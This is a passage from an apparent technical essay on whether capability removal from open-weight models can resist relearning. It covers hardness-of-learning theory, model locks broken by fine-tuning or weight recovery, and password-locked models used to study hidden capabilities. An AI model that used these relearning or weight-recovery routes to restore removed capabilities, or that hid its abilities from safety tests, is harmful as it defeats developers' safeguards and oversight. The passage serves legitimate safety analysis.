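| fresh examples at every step | 50.0% | – |

In the last column, the model saw each example about 320 times on average. The two settings are the same at 8,000 examples, so the difference there is presumably variation between runs. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, accuracy was only 51% even on the training data, so the transformer was learning slowly rather than memorizing. With 100,000 steps, it learned the parity perfectly. At 22 bits, it reached only 70% accuracy, even with 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps.

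Paren did not design this as an equal comparison. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and the learning rates and regularization differed. But the absolute numbers are striking for both architectures, because an 18-bit parity with 9 relevant bits has only 48,620 candidates, which a laptop could check in a moment.

### One fixed parity

Statistical-query bounds concern a parity drawn at random, or the worst parity for a given algorithm. In practice, networks also fail to learn the most obvious parity, the one over all the input bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain this failure for two simple architectures. A fixed function can be hard only for particular algorithms, so they have to prove hardness for specific architectures.

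Their main result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of the inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The starting weights are random Gaussian numbers, and each step follows the exact gradient plus some Gaussian noise. The loss is minus the correlation between output and label, so it is 0 for a useless network and $-1$ for a perfect one. A network with $|S|+1$ hidden units can compute the parity on a subset $S$ exactly, so capacity isn't the obstacle. Yet after $T$ steps, the loss is still within $e^{-|S|/18}$ of zero, except with probability

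$$\left(\frac{\eta\sqrt T}{2\sigma} + T + 2\right)e^{-|S|/18},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ the scale of both the noise and the starting weights.

The gradient depends on how well the parity correlates with a weighted vote of the bits. When all the weights are equal, this correlation can be as large as about $|S|^{-1/2}$, and the neuron with weights of 1 relied on the same property of majority votes. Shoshani and Shamir proved that with random Gaussian weights, the average squared correlation is below $6e^{-|S|/4}$, which is less than $10^{-10}$ for 100 bits. Regions with larger gradients exist, but they are so small that weights moved mostly by noise are very unlikely to reach one.

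For 1,000 hidden units, 5,000 steps and $\sigma = 0.01$, the theorem's conditions hold for the full parity only when inputs have at least about 1,070 bits, although networks fail in practice at a few dozen. A second theorem covers the more common squared loss, but only for a single ReLU neuron. Whether similar results hold for networks with hidden layers and squared loss, or for ordinary SGD on individual examples, remains open. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for an extremely broad class of architectures.

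The theorems also assume random starting weights, but an attacker with a released model starts from that model's weights. Shoshani and Shamir note that integer starting weights and a bump-shaped activation function are enough for a network to learn parities slightly better than chance.

### Flat saddle points

Flat saddle points can make training this slow, and Furman and colleagues found them in tree tensor networks. For parity, such a network is a tree of tables with eight numbers each. Each table combines two inputs into one output, and with the right numbers it computes their parity. A tree of $n-1$ such tables then computes the parity of $n$ bits.

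When every number in every table is ½, the output is the same for all inputs and the gradient is zero. This is a saddle point, because moving away from it lowers the loss, but only in certain directions. To improve, the output has to correlate with the parity of all $n$ bits. As long as any one of the $n/2$ tables at the bottom keeps its entries at ½, the output ignores two of the bits, and the four-bit example shows that such an output doesn't correlate with the parity at all. All of these tables therefore have to change together, and the benefit is a product of their small changes, which is why the bound of Furman and colleagues contains a high power. For 64 bits and a distance of 0.1, the loss falls by at most a constant times $10^{-33}$.

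However, from every point short of the optimum, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing along the way. Gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps also preserves the minimum-norm condition that rules out bad local minima. The obstacle is therefore that the loss surface is too flat, and training examples that also showed the parities of smaller groups of bits would give gradient descent a slope to follow.

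It is unclear how far this carries over to other networks. The results are about the exact average loss, for targets that the network can express, and bad local minima can return when these assumptions are relaxed. Furman and colleagues also identify one very flat saddle point for parity, but they don't prove that a typical training run passes near it.

### Gaussian elimination

An attacker who uses algebra has none of these problems. Add two inputs bit by bit without carrying, so that $1+1=0$. The label of the sum is then the sum of the two labels, because any bit that cancels appears in both. This lets a learner make new examples out of old ones. Suppose it has four examples of an unknown parity on four bits:

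- 1110 with label 1
- 0110 with label 0
- 1011 with label 1
- 0111 with label 1

The first two examples add up to 1000 with label 1, so the first bit is relevant. The second and fourth add up to 0001 with label 1, so the last bit is relevant. Adding both of these new examples to 1011 gives 0010 with label 1, and adding that to 0110 gives 0100 with label 1, so all four bits are relevant. This procedure is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, done modulo 2.

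For a parity on 1,000 bits, 1,010 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9%. Gaussian elimination then finds it in about $n^3 = 10^9$ bit operations, which takes a laptop less than a second. A learner that uses statistical queries with a tolerance of 0.001 would need about $10^{295}$ queries for the same problem. Elimination works just as well on a sparse parity as on the full one.

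To use elimination, the attacker must suspect that the target is a parity, but testing that suspicion takes a second of computing time. A developer who based a certificate on the SQ dimension of parities would be relying on a safeguard that basic linear algebra can defeat.

### Learning parity with noise

Wrong labels stop elimination, because errors add up along with the labels. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the sum of $s$ labels is right with probability

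$$\frac12 + \frac12(1-2\eta)^s,$$

as Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show by induction. On 1,000 bits, elimination typically adds about 500 examples to isolate one bit. With 10% of the labels wrong, the second term is around $10^{-49}$, so the answer is a coin flip.

A little noise is not enough, though. The attacker can collect a few thousand examples, pick about $n$ of them at random, run elimination and check the result on the rest. If all the labels it picked happen to be right, the result is the true subset, which fits nearly all the remaining examples. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The cost depends on how often $n$ labels are all right:

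| Share of wrong labels | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in $6\times10^{45}$ |
| 25% | 1 in $3\times10^{12}$ | 1 in $10^{125}$ |

With 1,000 bits and 1% noise, the attacker needs tens of thousands of eliminations, or a few times $10^{13}$ bit operations, which an ordinary computer can do in an afternoon.

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the problem of finding the hidden subset from random inputs with some labels randomly flipped. Cryptographers have built pseudorandom generators, encryption and message authentication on the assumption that LPN is hard. Trying every subset takes $2^n$ steps. The method of Blum and colleagues takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps and uses as many examples when the noise rate is a constant below one half.

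Their idea is to isolate a bit by adding together far fewer examples. For $n = 1000$, the attacker cuts the inputs into five blocks of 200 bits, sorts the examples into groups that agree on the last block, and adds one member of each group to each of the others. The last block of every sum is now zero. Three more rounds clear three more blocks. The resulting vectors are zero outside the first block, and each is the sum of only 16 original examples. With enough of these vectors, one will be 1 followed by 999 zeros, and its label indicates whether the first bit is relevant. With 10% noise this label is right 51.4% of the time, so the attacker repeats the procedure with new examples and takes a majority vote.

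A block of 200 bits has $2^{200}$ possible values, and the procedure needs about five times that many examples, or $8\times10^{60}$, for each vote. That is far below $2^{1000}$ but still out of reach for any attacker. Lyubashevsky found in 2005 that slightly more than $n$ examples are enough if the attacker generates the rest by adding random combinations of them, but the running time rises to $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026), both results were still the state of the art in September 2026.

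Kothari and colleagues found another case where a lower bound for one family of algorithms overstates how hard a problem is. They studied the task of certifying that no subset fits noticeably more than half of a set of random labels. Theorists often use the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful general method, to gauge hardness. On a close relative of LPN, it fails at this task until it reaches a size that normally indicates $2^{\Omega(n)}$ steps, but an algorithm based on the block method needs only $2^{O(n/\log n)}$.

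Noise also doesn't enlarge the search space of a sparse parity. Theorists believe that learning a noisy parity on $k$ of $n$ bits takes $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, which is feasible for small $k$. With three relevant bits out of 1,000, the attacker can test all $1.7\times10^8$ candidates on a few hundred examples and keep the one that fits best. Noise doesn't hinder gradient descent more than other algorithms, either. In Paren's experiments, label noise led the perceptron to memorize wrong labels, while the transformer was relatively insensitive to noise and was affected more by the number of bits.

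A defender relying on LPN would need many relevant bits and a substantial share of wrong labels. The defender might be able to design for many relevant bits, but the attacker controls the labels, because in a relearning attack they belong to the attacker's own dataset. LPN gives the learner one noisy label for each random input and no way to check it, whereas an attacker can consult better sources, pay someone to verify the answers, or ask several people the same question. If nine independent answers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 0.09% of the time. On 1,000 bits, the chance that 1,000 labels are all right then rises from 1 in $6\times10^{45}$ to about 41%, so two or three eliminations should be enough to find the relevant bits.

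The errors might not be independent, for instance if every available source repeats the same mistake. A developer could try to cause this by planting false answers in public data, but that would affect only attackers who rely on those data, not those who write their own examples or check the answers independently. For a 1,000-bit parity, a certificate based on LPN would have to assume that at least several percent of every attacker's labels are wrong, and that no attacker has the resources to correct them.

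## Pseudorandom functions and hardness against every efficient learner

Gaussian elimination learns parities efficiently when every label is correct, so they are hard for all known algorithms only when some labels are wrong. A function with no pattern that an efficient algorithm could exploit would be hard to learn even from correct labels.

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) turned this idea into a definition. It opens with a challenge from Alan Turing, who had programmed a computer in Manchester to answer any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing wrote that he "would defy anyone to learn from these replies" enough about the program to predict its answer to a new number.

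### The definition as a game

A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a family of functions $F_s$, one for each key $s$. Anyone who has the key can compute $F_s(x)$ quickly. The other requirement concerns a tester who does not have it, and it takes the form of a game:

1. A referee flips a coin. On heads, the referee picks a random key $s$ and uses the function $F_s$. On tails, the referee uses a function $R$ chosen at random from all functions with the same inputs and outputs.
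2. The tester names an input and gets the function's value there. The tester can repeat this as often as the budget allows, and can choose each input in the light of earlier replies.
3. The tester either accepts the function as a keyed one or rejects it.

The tester's advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[\text{accepts } F_s] - \Pr[\text{accepts } R]\big| .$$

The family is pseudorandom if every tester within a stated computing budget has a negligible advantage.

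Parities fail this test. The tester picks two inputs $a$ and $b$, asks for the values at $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ (adding without carrying), and checks whether the first two values add up to the third. A parity always passes, and a random function passes half the time, so ten rounds expose a random function with probability above 99.9%. A PRF has to hide all such identities. Goldreich and colleagues point out a similar identity in RSA, a widely used cipher. Its inverse is hard to compute, but anyone who knows the inverse at two numbers can work out the inverse at their product.

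The standard cipher AES, with a 128-bit key, serves as an example. Bogdanov and Rosen note in their survey *Pseudorandom Functions* that cryptographers model AES as a pseudorandom permutation, a close relative of a PRF, and that this was a criterion in its design. (A permutation never gives two inputs the same output, but a tester would need around $2^{64}$ questions to notice.) Suppose the input is a 128-bit block and the label is the first bit of the encrypted block. An ordinary processor with the key can compute tens of millions of labels per second. Without the key, a machine testing a trillion keys per second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all.

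As in the earlier example with 100-bit keys, the attacker's only obstacle is computation, because almost certainly only one of the $2^{128}$ keys fits 150 examples.

### From a learner to a tester

Suppose a learner sees $q$ examples of $F_s$ for a random key, and then predicts the label of a fresh random input with probability $\frac12+\gamma$. This learner can be turned into a tester:

1. Run the learner. Whenever it wants an example, ask the referee for it.
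2. Pick a fresh random input $x^*$ and get the learner's prediction.
3. Ask the referee for the true value at $x^*$, and accept if the two agree.

If the referee uses a keyed function, the tester accepts with probability $\frac12+\gamma$. If the referee uses a random function, the value at $x^*$ is a coin flip independent of the learner's examples, so the tester accepts half the time, unless $x^*$ is one of the earlier inputs. For 128-bit inputs, that happens with probability at most $q/2^{128}$. The tester's advantage is therefore almost exactly $\gamma$, and it uses one more question than the learner. If no tester within the budget has a noticeable advantage, no learner within roughly the same budget can predict noticeably better than a coin flip.

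This argument applies to any efficient learner, including gradient descent on a transformer with any starting weights, or an algebraic method that nobody has invented yet. It also holds when the learner chooses its own inputs, so a defender who uses a PRF can drop the fifth premise's exclusion of attackers who do this. The theorem still doesn't cover learners that see examples showing steps of the computation.

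Goldreich and colleagues also describe a stricter test. After querying the function, the algorithm picks a new input and receives two strings in random order. One is the function's value at that input and the other is random. The algorithm still can't tell them apart much better than by guessing. So an attacker with a candidate answer would have no efficient way to check it without a source that can already compute the function.

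Suppose that no tester using fewer than $2^{100}$ operations has an advantage above one in a million against AES. Then no learner with that budget can predict more than about 50.0001% of fresh labels correctly. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models on its 550 billion tokens took about $2.3\times10^{22}$ operations. An attacker could repeat that run 50 million times and still do barely better than guessing. This would be a very strong guarantee for a developer if the removed capability were computing AES with an unknown key.

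### What a PRF assumes

Nobody has proved that PRFs exist. Checking whether a key fits the examples is quick, so if P equalled NP (if every problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly), a tester could find the key and win the game. But the assumption that PRFs exist is among the weakest in cryptography. As Bogdanov and Rosen recount, PRFs exist if and only if one-way functions do.

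One direction of that equivalence rests on a construction by Goldreich and colleagues. It starts from a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches $n$ random bits into $2n$ bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Later work showed how to build such a generator from any one-way function. Call the two halves of the output $G_0(s)$ and $G_1(s)$. To evaluate the PRF, start with the key and go through the input bit by bit. At each bit apply $G$ to the current string, keeping the first half if the bit is 0 and the second half if it is 1. For the input 010,

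$$F_s(010) = G_0\big(G_1(G_0(s))\big).$$

This amounts to walking down a binary tree to one of its leaves. For 128-bit inputs the tree has $2^{128}$ leaves, far too many to store, but reaching any one of them takes only 128 applications of $G$. The proof replaces the strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time. A tester who noticed any of these replacements could also tell the generator's output from random bits.

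Empirical evidence also supports this hardness. Neural networks have not broken any standardized cryptographic primitive, although they have solved supposedly intractable problems in many other fields. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point this out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and don't expect neural networks to break one.

The table compares PRFs with the other two sources of hardness.

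| Source of hardness | Learners it covers | What it assumes | Needs label noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical-query bounds | those that use only approximate averages | nothing | no |
| Learning parity with noise | every efficient algorithm, given random inputs | that this problem is hard | yes |
| Pseudorandom functions | every efficient algorithm, even one that chooses its inputs | that one-way functions exist | no |

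### How small a hard network can be

A neural network can compute AES. With ReLU units, the logical AND of two bits $a$ and $b$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and the exclusive OR (which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1) is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. Circuits for AES have a few tens of thousands of such gates, so a network with a few hundred thousand units and the key built into its weights is enough, which is far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters.

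Such a network has many layers, however, and theorists have mostly asked how shallow a network can be and still be hard to learn. Hardness results for shallow networks also apply to any larger class of models that contains them, because a learner for every function in the larger class would also learn those in the smaller one. All the results below allow the learner to output any efficient program as its guess, not just a network of the same kind.

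The earliest of these results, published in full by Kearns and Valiant in 1994, uses the same kind of reasoning as the cube-root example. It shows that learning finite automata is at least as hard as breaking RSA, factoring certain products of two primes, or recognizing squares modulo such a product, according to *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021). (A finite automaton reads its input once from left to right and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in.) The result holds even for automata with only $n^{\epsilon}$ states on inputs of length $n$, where $\epsilon$ is any positive constant. Exponents like this are less impressive than they look, because a proof can usually reach them by padding the input with bits that the function ignores, which increases $n$ and so makes the automaton small relative to its input.

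In 2006, Klivans and Sherstov proved a hardness result for intersections of halfspaces, which are closer to neural networks. A halfspace is the set of inputs for which some weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so it corresponds to a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. An input is in the intersection of several halfspaces if all the corresponding neurons fire. They showed that no efficient algorithm learns intersections of $n^{\epsilon}$ halfspaces, assuming that a problem about finding short vectors in lattices is hard. Daniely and Vardi note that the same then holds for networks with one hidden layer of $n^{\epsilon}$ units.

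Both theorems are distribution-free, meaning they rule out only a learner that succeeds under every distribution of inputs. A learner might still do well on the inputs it actually receives. This is a serious gap for a defender, because an attacker needs only one distribution on which learning works.

Daniely and Vardi closed part of it by assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator starts from a secret string of $n$ bits. It computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule to the bits at a few positions in the string, which are chosen at random and made public. One candidate rule adds some of these bits and the majority vote of the others, modulo 2. Under a conjecture by Applebaum and Lovett, 10 bits for the sum and 73 for the vote are enough to stretch $n$ secret bits into $n^2$ pseudorandom ones.

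Daniely and Vardi turn this into a learning problem by treating the secret string as the target, each choice of positions as an input, and the resulting output bit as its label. They run the learner on some of the output bits and test it on the rest. If the bits came from the generator, a small network labels all of them correctly, so a learner for small networks will make few errors. If the bits are truly random, the learner will be wrong about half the time. So the learner can again be used as a test, this time to distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

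Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm learns networks of depth 3 (counting the output unit as a layer) with $n^{\epsilon}$ hidden units, whether the inputs are uniformly random bits or independent Gaussian numbers. Distribution-free learning is hard even for networks with one hidden layer, as long as the number of hidden units grows with $n$, however slowly.

Daniely and Vardi also give a lower bound for a fixed number $k$ of hidden units. It uses the specific rule above and is again distribution-free. If the conjecture is right, learning takes at least on the order of $n^{k/21}$ steps. Ignoring constants, a network with 1,000 input bits and 21 hidden units takes about 1,000 steps, which is a trivial amount of computation. With 168 hidden units, it takes $10^{24}$. The bound is therefore substantial for some networks that are small by modern standards, but for the smallest networks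 it covers, it is substantial only when $n$ is enormous.

### Two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of hidden layers needed for hardness by one more, to two, assuming that learning with rounding is hard. In this problem, the secret is a vector $w$ of $n$ whole numbers between 0 and $q-1$. Each input is a random vector $x$ of the same kind, and its label is $w\cdot x$ reduced modulo $q$ and rounded to one of $p$ levels.

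For example, let $q=16$, $p=4$, $w=(3,5,7)$ and $x=(2,1,4)$. The inner product of $w$ and $x$ is $6+5+28=39$, which is 7 modulo 16. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 4 gives 8, or level 2. The learner receives only the level, which would be the same for remainders of 6, 8 and 9. This rounding defeats elimination, because adding labels together also adds their rounding errors.

Rounding thus does the job that noise does for parities, but every label is correct, so an attacker gains nothing by checking the labels.

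Such a label is a function of one weighted sum, and a layer of ReLU units can represent that function. Under the same assumption, then, even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn when the inputs are uniformly random bits.

For Gaussian inputs, the network first has to convert real numbers to integers. In the simplest case, it replaces each coordinate with a bit indicating whether the coordinate is positive. A ReLU network with moderate weights can't jump from 0 to 1, so it has to use a steep ramp around zero. When a coordinate falls on the ramp, the "bit" is a fraction and the rest of the computation is meaningless. Daniely and Vardi had solved this by adding units that detect such coordinates and force the output to zero.

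With that trick, a learner for the Gaussian problem also solves the problem with bits. The attacker takes an example with bits and replaces each 1 with a random positive number and each 0 with a random negative number, so that the coordinates are Gaussian. The attacker can also tell when the network's output would be forced towards zero, and adjusts the label to match. Daniely and Vardi's version of this step adds two layers to the network, and Chen and colleagues' version adds only one.

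If some polynomial-time algorithm learns networks with two hidden layers from Gaussian inputs and noise-free labels, then learning with rounding is much easier than cryptographers believe. However, this theorem only concerns learning to a very small squared error, which shrinks as the number of inputs grows. An algorithm that learned the function roughly would not contradict the theorem, and a rough version of a capability might be enough for an attacker.

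Chen and colleagues also prove an unconditional statistical-query lower bound for the same kind of network. Their first proof hides a parity inside the network, but they call the bound "somewhat unconvincing" because a learner can discard the inputs that land on a ramp, read off the signs of the others, and run Gaussian elimination. They therefore give a second proof that uses learning with rounding.

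This bound, too, becomes strong only for very large inputs. With the paper's illustrative parameter, learning takes about $2^{2^{\sqrt{\log_2 d}}}$ queries for $d$ inputs, ignoring constants and the tolerance. To reach $2^{128}$ queries, $d$ has to be $2^{49}$, or more than 500 trillion. It has to be this large because of padding and because the function must fit into two layers. AES gets the same security from 128 input bits but needs a deeper network.

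A learner that can pick its own inputs is harder to stop. By doing so, an efficient algorithm can learn any network with one hidden layer. Deeper networks can compute PRFs. Chen and colleagues show that if a network with $L$ hidden layers can compute a PRF on bits, then networks with $L+2$ hidden layers are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs, even for a learner that can ask for the label of any point. Such a learner cannot efficiently reach even a moderate squared error of 1/16. The shallowest PRFs based on widely believed assumptions need four hidden layers, so the result applies to networks with six. These PRFs rely on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard conjecture about powers in certain finite groups.

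For networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, label noise still seems to matter. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that learning these networks is hard when the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise, assuming that a continuous version of a standard lattice problem is hard. Chen and colleagues listed the noiseless case as an open question in 2022. The known efficient algorithms needed extra assumptions about the network, but nobody had shown that those assumptions were necessary.

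### Worst-case and average-case hardness

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on at least one instance. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on nearly all instances drawn from a stated distribution. For example, nobody knows an efficient way to find a factor of every composite 600-digit number, but half of all 600-digit numbers are even, so 2 is a factor. To get a hard instance, cryptographers multiply two random 300-digit primes.

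Worst-case hardness is of little use to a developer who releases one model and needs every feasible attack on it to fail. It guarantees that each feasible attack fails on some target, but the target may differ from attack to attack, and there may be no known way to find such targets. The developer needs average-case hardness and a sampler, a fast procedure for drawing instances from the hard distribution.

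One-way functions provide both. The sampler picks the secret first and derives the instance from it, as with the two primes. For a PRF, the secret is a random key, which determines the function. Picking the functions themselves at random would not work. Bogdanov and Rosen consider a family of $2^n$ functions picked at random from all possible ones. No efficient tester could distinguish its members from random functions, but almost certainly nobody could compute them efficiently either.

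This is why the assumption that P differs from NP, which concerns the worst case, is not enough for any of these theorems. Daniely and Vardi add that it is very difficult to derive hardness of learning from NP-hard problems when the learner may output any program, and that all known lower bounds for such learners start from cryptographic or average-case hardness assumptions.

Lattice problems connect worst-case hardness to average-case hardness. A lattice is the set of points reachable by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors, and a typical lattice problem is to find the shortest nonzero vector. Learning with errors resembles learning with rounding, but uses small random errors instead of rounding. An algorithm that solves *random* instances of learning with errors would also solve *every* instance of certain lattice problems. A defender can therefore draw a random secret and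 rely on the assumption that those lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

The guarantee is weaker for learning with rounding, the version used in the two-layer theorem. Cryptographers conjecture that it is as hard as worst-case lattice problems, and they have proposed encryption schemes based on it. But for $q$ as small as that theorem needs, the known proofs require $q$ to be at least about $mBp$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $B$ is the size of the errors in the corresponding lattice problem. With 10,000 examples, $B=10$ and $p=2$, $q$ must be at least about 200,000. Chen and colleagues' direct construction uses on the order of $q^2n$ units, so a secret of 500 numbers would require around $2\times10^{13}$ units, thousands of times the number of parameters in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

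### Networks trained on ordinary data

Each of these theorems shows that a class of networks contains some that are hard to learn, with weights that encode a random secret. The theorem would still hold if every other network in the class were easy to learn, so it does not imply that networks trained on ordinary data are hard to learn.

Daniely and Vardi mention an earlier result of theirs that comes somewhat closer to covering trained models. It shows that depth-2 networks are hard to learn even if their weights come from a "natural" distribution, assuming it is hard to certify that random logical formulas of a certain kind have no solution. But these weights are still drawn at random, whereas a trained model's weights come from fitting data.

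Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa stress that hard functions are unusual. With few exceptions, cryptographic functions come from careful design and rely on rigid arithmetic, and a small change to an implementation can destroy their security. The researchers found one exception in a common building block of machine learning, a random linear map that compresses its input. Finding two inputs that give nearly the same output is hard for this map, but learning the map from examples is a different problem that takes only linear algebra.

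If a model learned a capability from ordinary text, it did so by gradient descent from random weights, in a number of steps that the developer could run. The developer who later removes the capability therefore already knows a dataset and an amount of compute that are enough to learn it. The PRF theorem applies to developers as well as attackers, so no feasible training run on inputs and outputs alone could have taught a model AES with an unknown key. A developer who wanted such a function in a model would have to put the key there on purpose.

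## Who holds the secret when the weights are public

A pseudorandom function is easy to compute for people who have its key and infeasible to learn for everyone else. In cryptography, the key is usually shared by people who trust each other, such as a bank and its customer, and an eavesdropper doesn't have it. But when a developer publishes a model, honest users and attackers download the same file, so if the file contains the key, they all have it. A network with an AES key built into its weights is hard to learn from its outputs, but an attacker who has the network can run it without learning the function.

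A developer who wants to use this kind of hardness therefore has to decide whether to have a key and where to keep it. The developer can delete the capability, so that there is no key. Alternatively, the developer can leave the capability in the weights and keep the key elsewhere, or make the whole model work only on inputs in a secret code.

### Signed inputs

Hardness can protect a model in a related problem, where the attacker alters the input instead of the weights. Many classifiers make few errors on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can fool them by changing a few bits of the input. Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, defend such a classifier with digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Nobody without the private key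 can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages.

The construction attaches a short signature to every input. The new classifier checks the signature, then outputs the old classifier's label if the signature is valid and rejects the input otherwise. An attacker who alters the input needs a signature for the altered version and can't make one.

With a single pair of keys, only the holder of the private key could produce examples, and someone would have to tell the learner the public key separately. So Garg and colleagues draw a fresh pair for every input and attach the public key along with the signature. To stop an attacker from swapping in their own public key, they encode the attached key with an error-correcting code, which lets the classifier recover the original even after many changes. Suppose the encoded key has 100,000 bits and the code can repair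 10,000 errors. An efficient attacker who may change 10,000 bits can then barely raise the classifier's error above its ordinary rate. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find a valid signature by trying every possible one, and would only have to change the signature and the few bits that fool the old classifier.

This doesn't work for every problem. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had shown earlier that if the parts of an input are independent and the attacker is limited in how many parts it can change, an efficient attacker can find adversarial inputs by changing only a small share of the parts.

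Nothing in the signature-checking classifier is secret, so the attacker may read all of it, but must not be able to edit it. In the formal definition, a challenger trains the classifier and keeps it fixed, and the attacker wins by submitting an altered input that this classifier mislabels. Someone who has the program on their own computer can delete the signature check and call the old classifier directly. A relearning attacker is in this position because they run the model themselves.

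### Deleting the capability

Spanish can serve as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability. If a developer removes every trace of Spanish from an English-language model and releases it, an attacker can collect Spanish text and fine-tune the model on it. This attack doesn't involve a PRF. Even if the developer has secret keys, Spanish grammar doesn't depend on them, and the attacker's training examples would be the same without them. The proof that PRFs are hard to learn doesn't cover Spanish, because it compares a keyed function with a random one.

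So the third premise fails, because the removed capability is an ordinary function that networks learn from ordinary examples. An attacker may still need a fair amount of text and training to restore a capability such as Spanish. But no hardness theorem sets a minimum for how much, and the amount can be tiny. Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose internal representation contains no information about the removed answers, yet a single gradient step restores them.

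To defend the premise, someone would have to show that the capability itself contains a function that is hard to learn. Trusted hardware (a chip that keeps its contents secret even from the computer's owner) doesn't help, because the developer has left no secret in the weights to protect.

### Locking the capability

Suppose the developer puts everything the model knows about Spanish into a separate block of weights, encrypts the block, and publishes the ciphertext along with the rest of the model. The developer gives authorized users the key.

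Good encryption makes the ciphertext indistinguishable from random bits for anyone without the key. Suppose an attacker without the key uses the ciphertext to restore Spanish in 500 steps. The attack must work about equally well with random bits in place of the ciphertext, since otherwise it would be an efficient way to tell the two apart. Anyone can generate random bits, so the same attack would work even if the developer had deleted the block from the release. If the rest of the model contains no Spanish, a perfect lock therefore gives the same recovery time as deletion, and it doesn't make Spanish any harder to learn from Spanish text.

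Here the first five premises can all hold for the problem of opening the lock, and the sixth still fails. Opening the lock is infeasible, but the attacker can take the easier route of training the unencrypted part of the model to give the same answers.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe the closest real system in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. Their secret key lists pairs of attention heads and neurons in different layers that an authorized user has to swap, about 5% of the parameters. Rearranging a finished model would destroy it, so they train both arrangements together from the start. In a model with 650 million parameters, the keyed arrangement learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens of text, while the public arrangement did not improve in Spanish. In a model with 180 million parameters, the keyed arrangement memorized all 400 invented biographies in a private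 dataset, and the public one could recall none. El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock resists extraction by fine-tuning and attackers who have part of the key.

The two experiments have very different implications for a defender because only the Spanish data is available elsewhere. An attacker who can't extract the biographies has nothing to train on. The Spanish text came from FineWeb2, a collection of web pages that anyone can download, so an attacker who wants a Spanish-speaking model can train the public arrangement on the same 4 billion tokens without breaking the lock.

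The system also differs from the ideal lock because its published weights aren't ciphertext. All the values the model learned from private data are in the file, but in the wrong places for a public user. The argument about random bits doesn't apply to these values, so the claim that they give no head start depends on tests.

Earlier locks, mostly on small image classifiers, illustrate the easier route, which is to fine-tune the locked weights. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a forum post that reviews four of these locks, describes one that changed only 23 to 48 parameters and lowered accuracy by more than 80%. According to the post, an attacker with some of the training data can reverse this by fine-tuning. Another lock used a key to flip the signs inside chosen neurons. Its designers found that fine-tuning the locked weights gave lower accuracy than training from random weights. Even so, fine-tuning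 them on a small fraction of the data reached high accuracy, because the task was easy. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that even legitimate fine-tuning after release degrades such locks, because it shifts parameters that the schemes treat as fixed.

Some schemes don't even protect the weights they are meant to hide. TaylorMLP publishes a transformed version of part of a language model's weights, which users can run, but only slowly. It has no key and relies on the transformation being hard to invert. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines security for such releases through games like the one for PRFs, and then breaks TaylorMLP. On six models with up to 13 billion parameters, its attacks recovered at least 99.7% of the hidden weights to within 1% of their true values. The most expensive attack took under ten minutes and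 cost 22 cents.

A reduction to a standard cryptographic problem would rule out that kind of failure, but not the easier route of learning the locked capability from another source. A lock protects a capability only if that route is impractical, for instance because the necessary data exist nowhere else. Trusted hardware could stop authorized users from leaking the key, but they could still pass on the model's answers, which an attacker could use as training examples.

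### Passwords in the prompt

A developer could also make the model itself check the key, by training it to use a capability only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers have studied such models for another reason, to find out whether fine-tuning reveals abilities that a model doesn't show in safety tests. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well with the password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model, then fine-tuned them without the password.

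For tasks that need a long answer, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer is more informative and harder to memorize than a choice between options. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

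Demonstrations from a weaker model with 7 billion parameters did not restore the locked models' full performance, no matter how many the researchers used. Rewarding the locked models for correct answers, without any demonstrations, recovered most of the performance on code but failed when a model almost never answered correctly.

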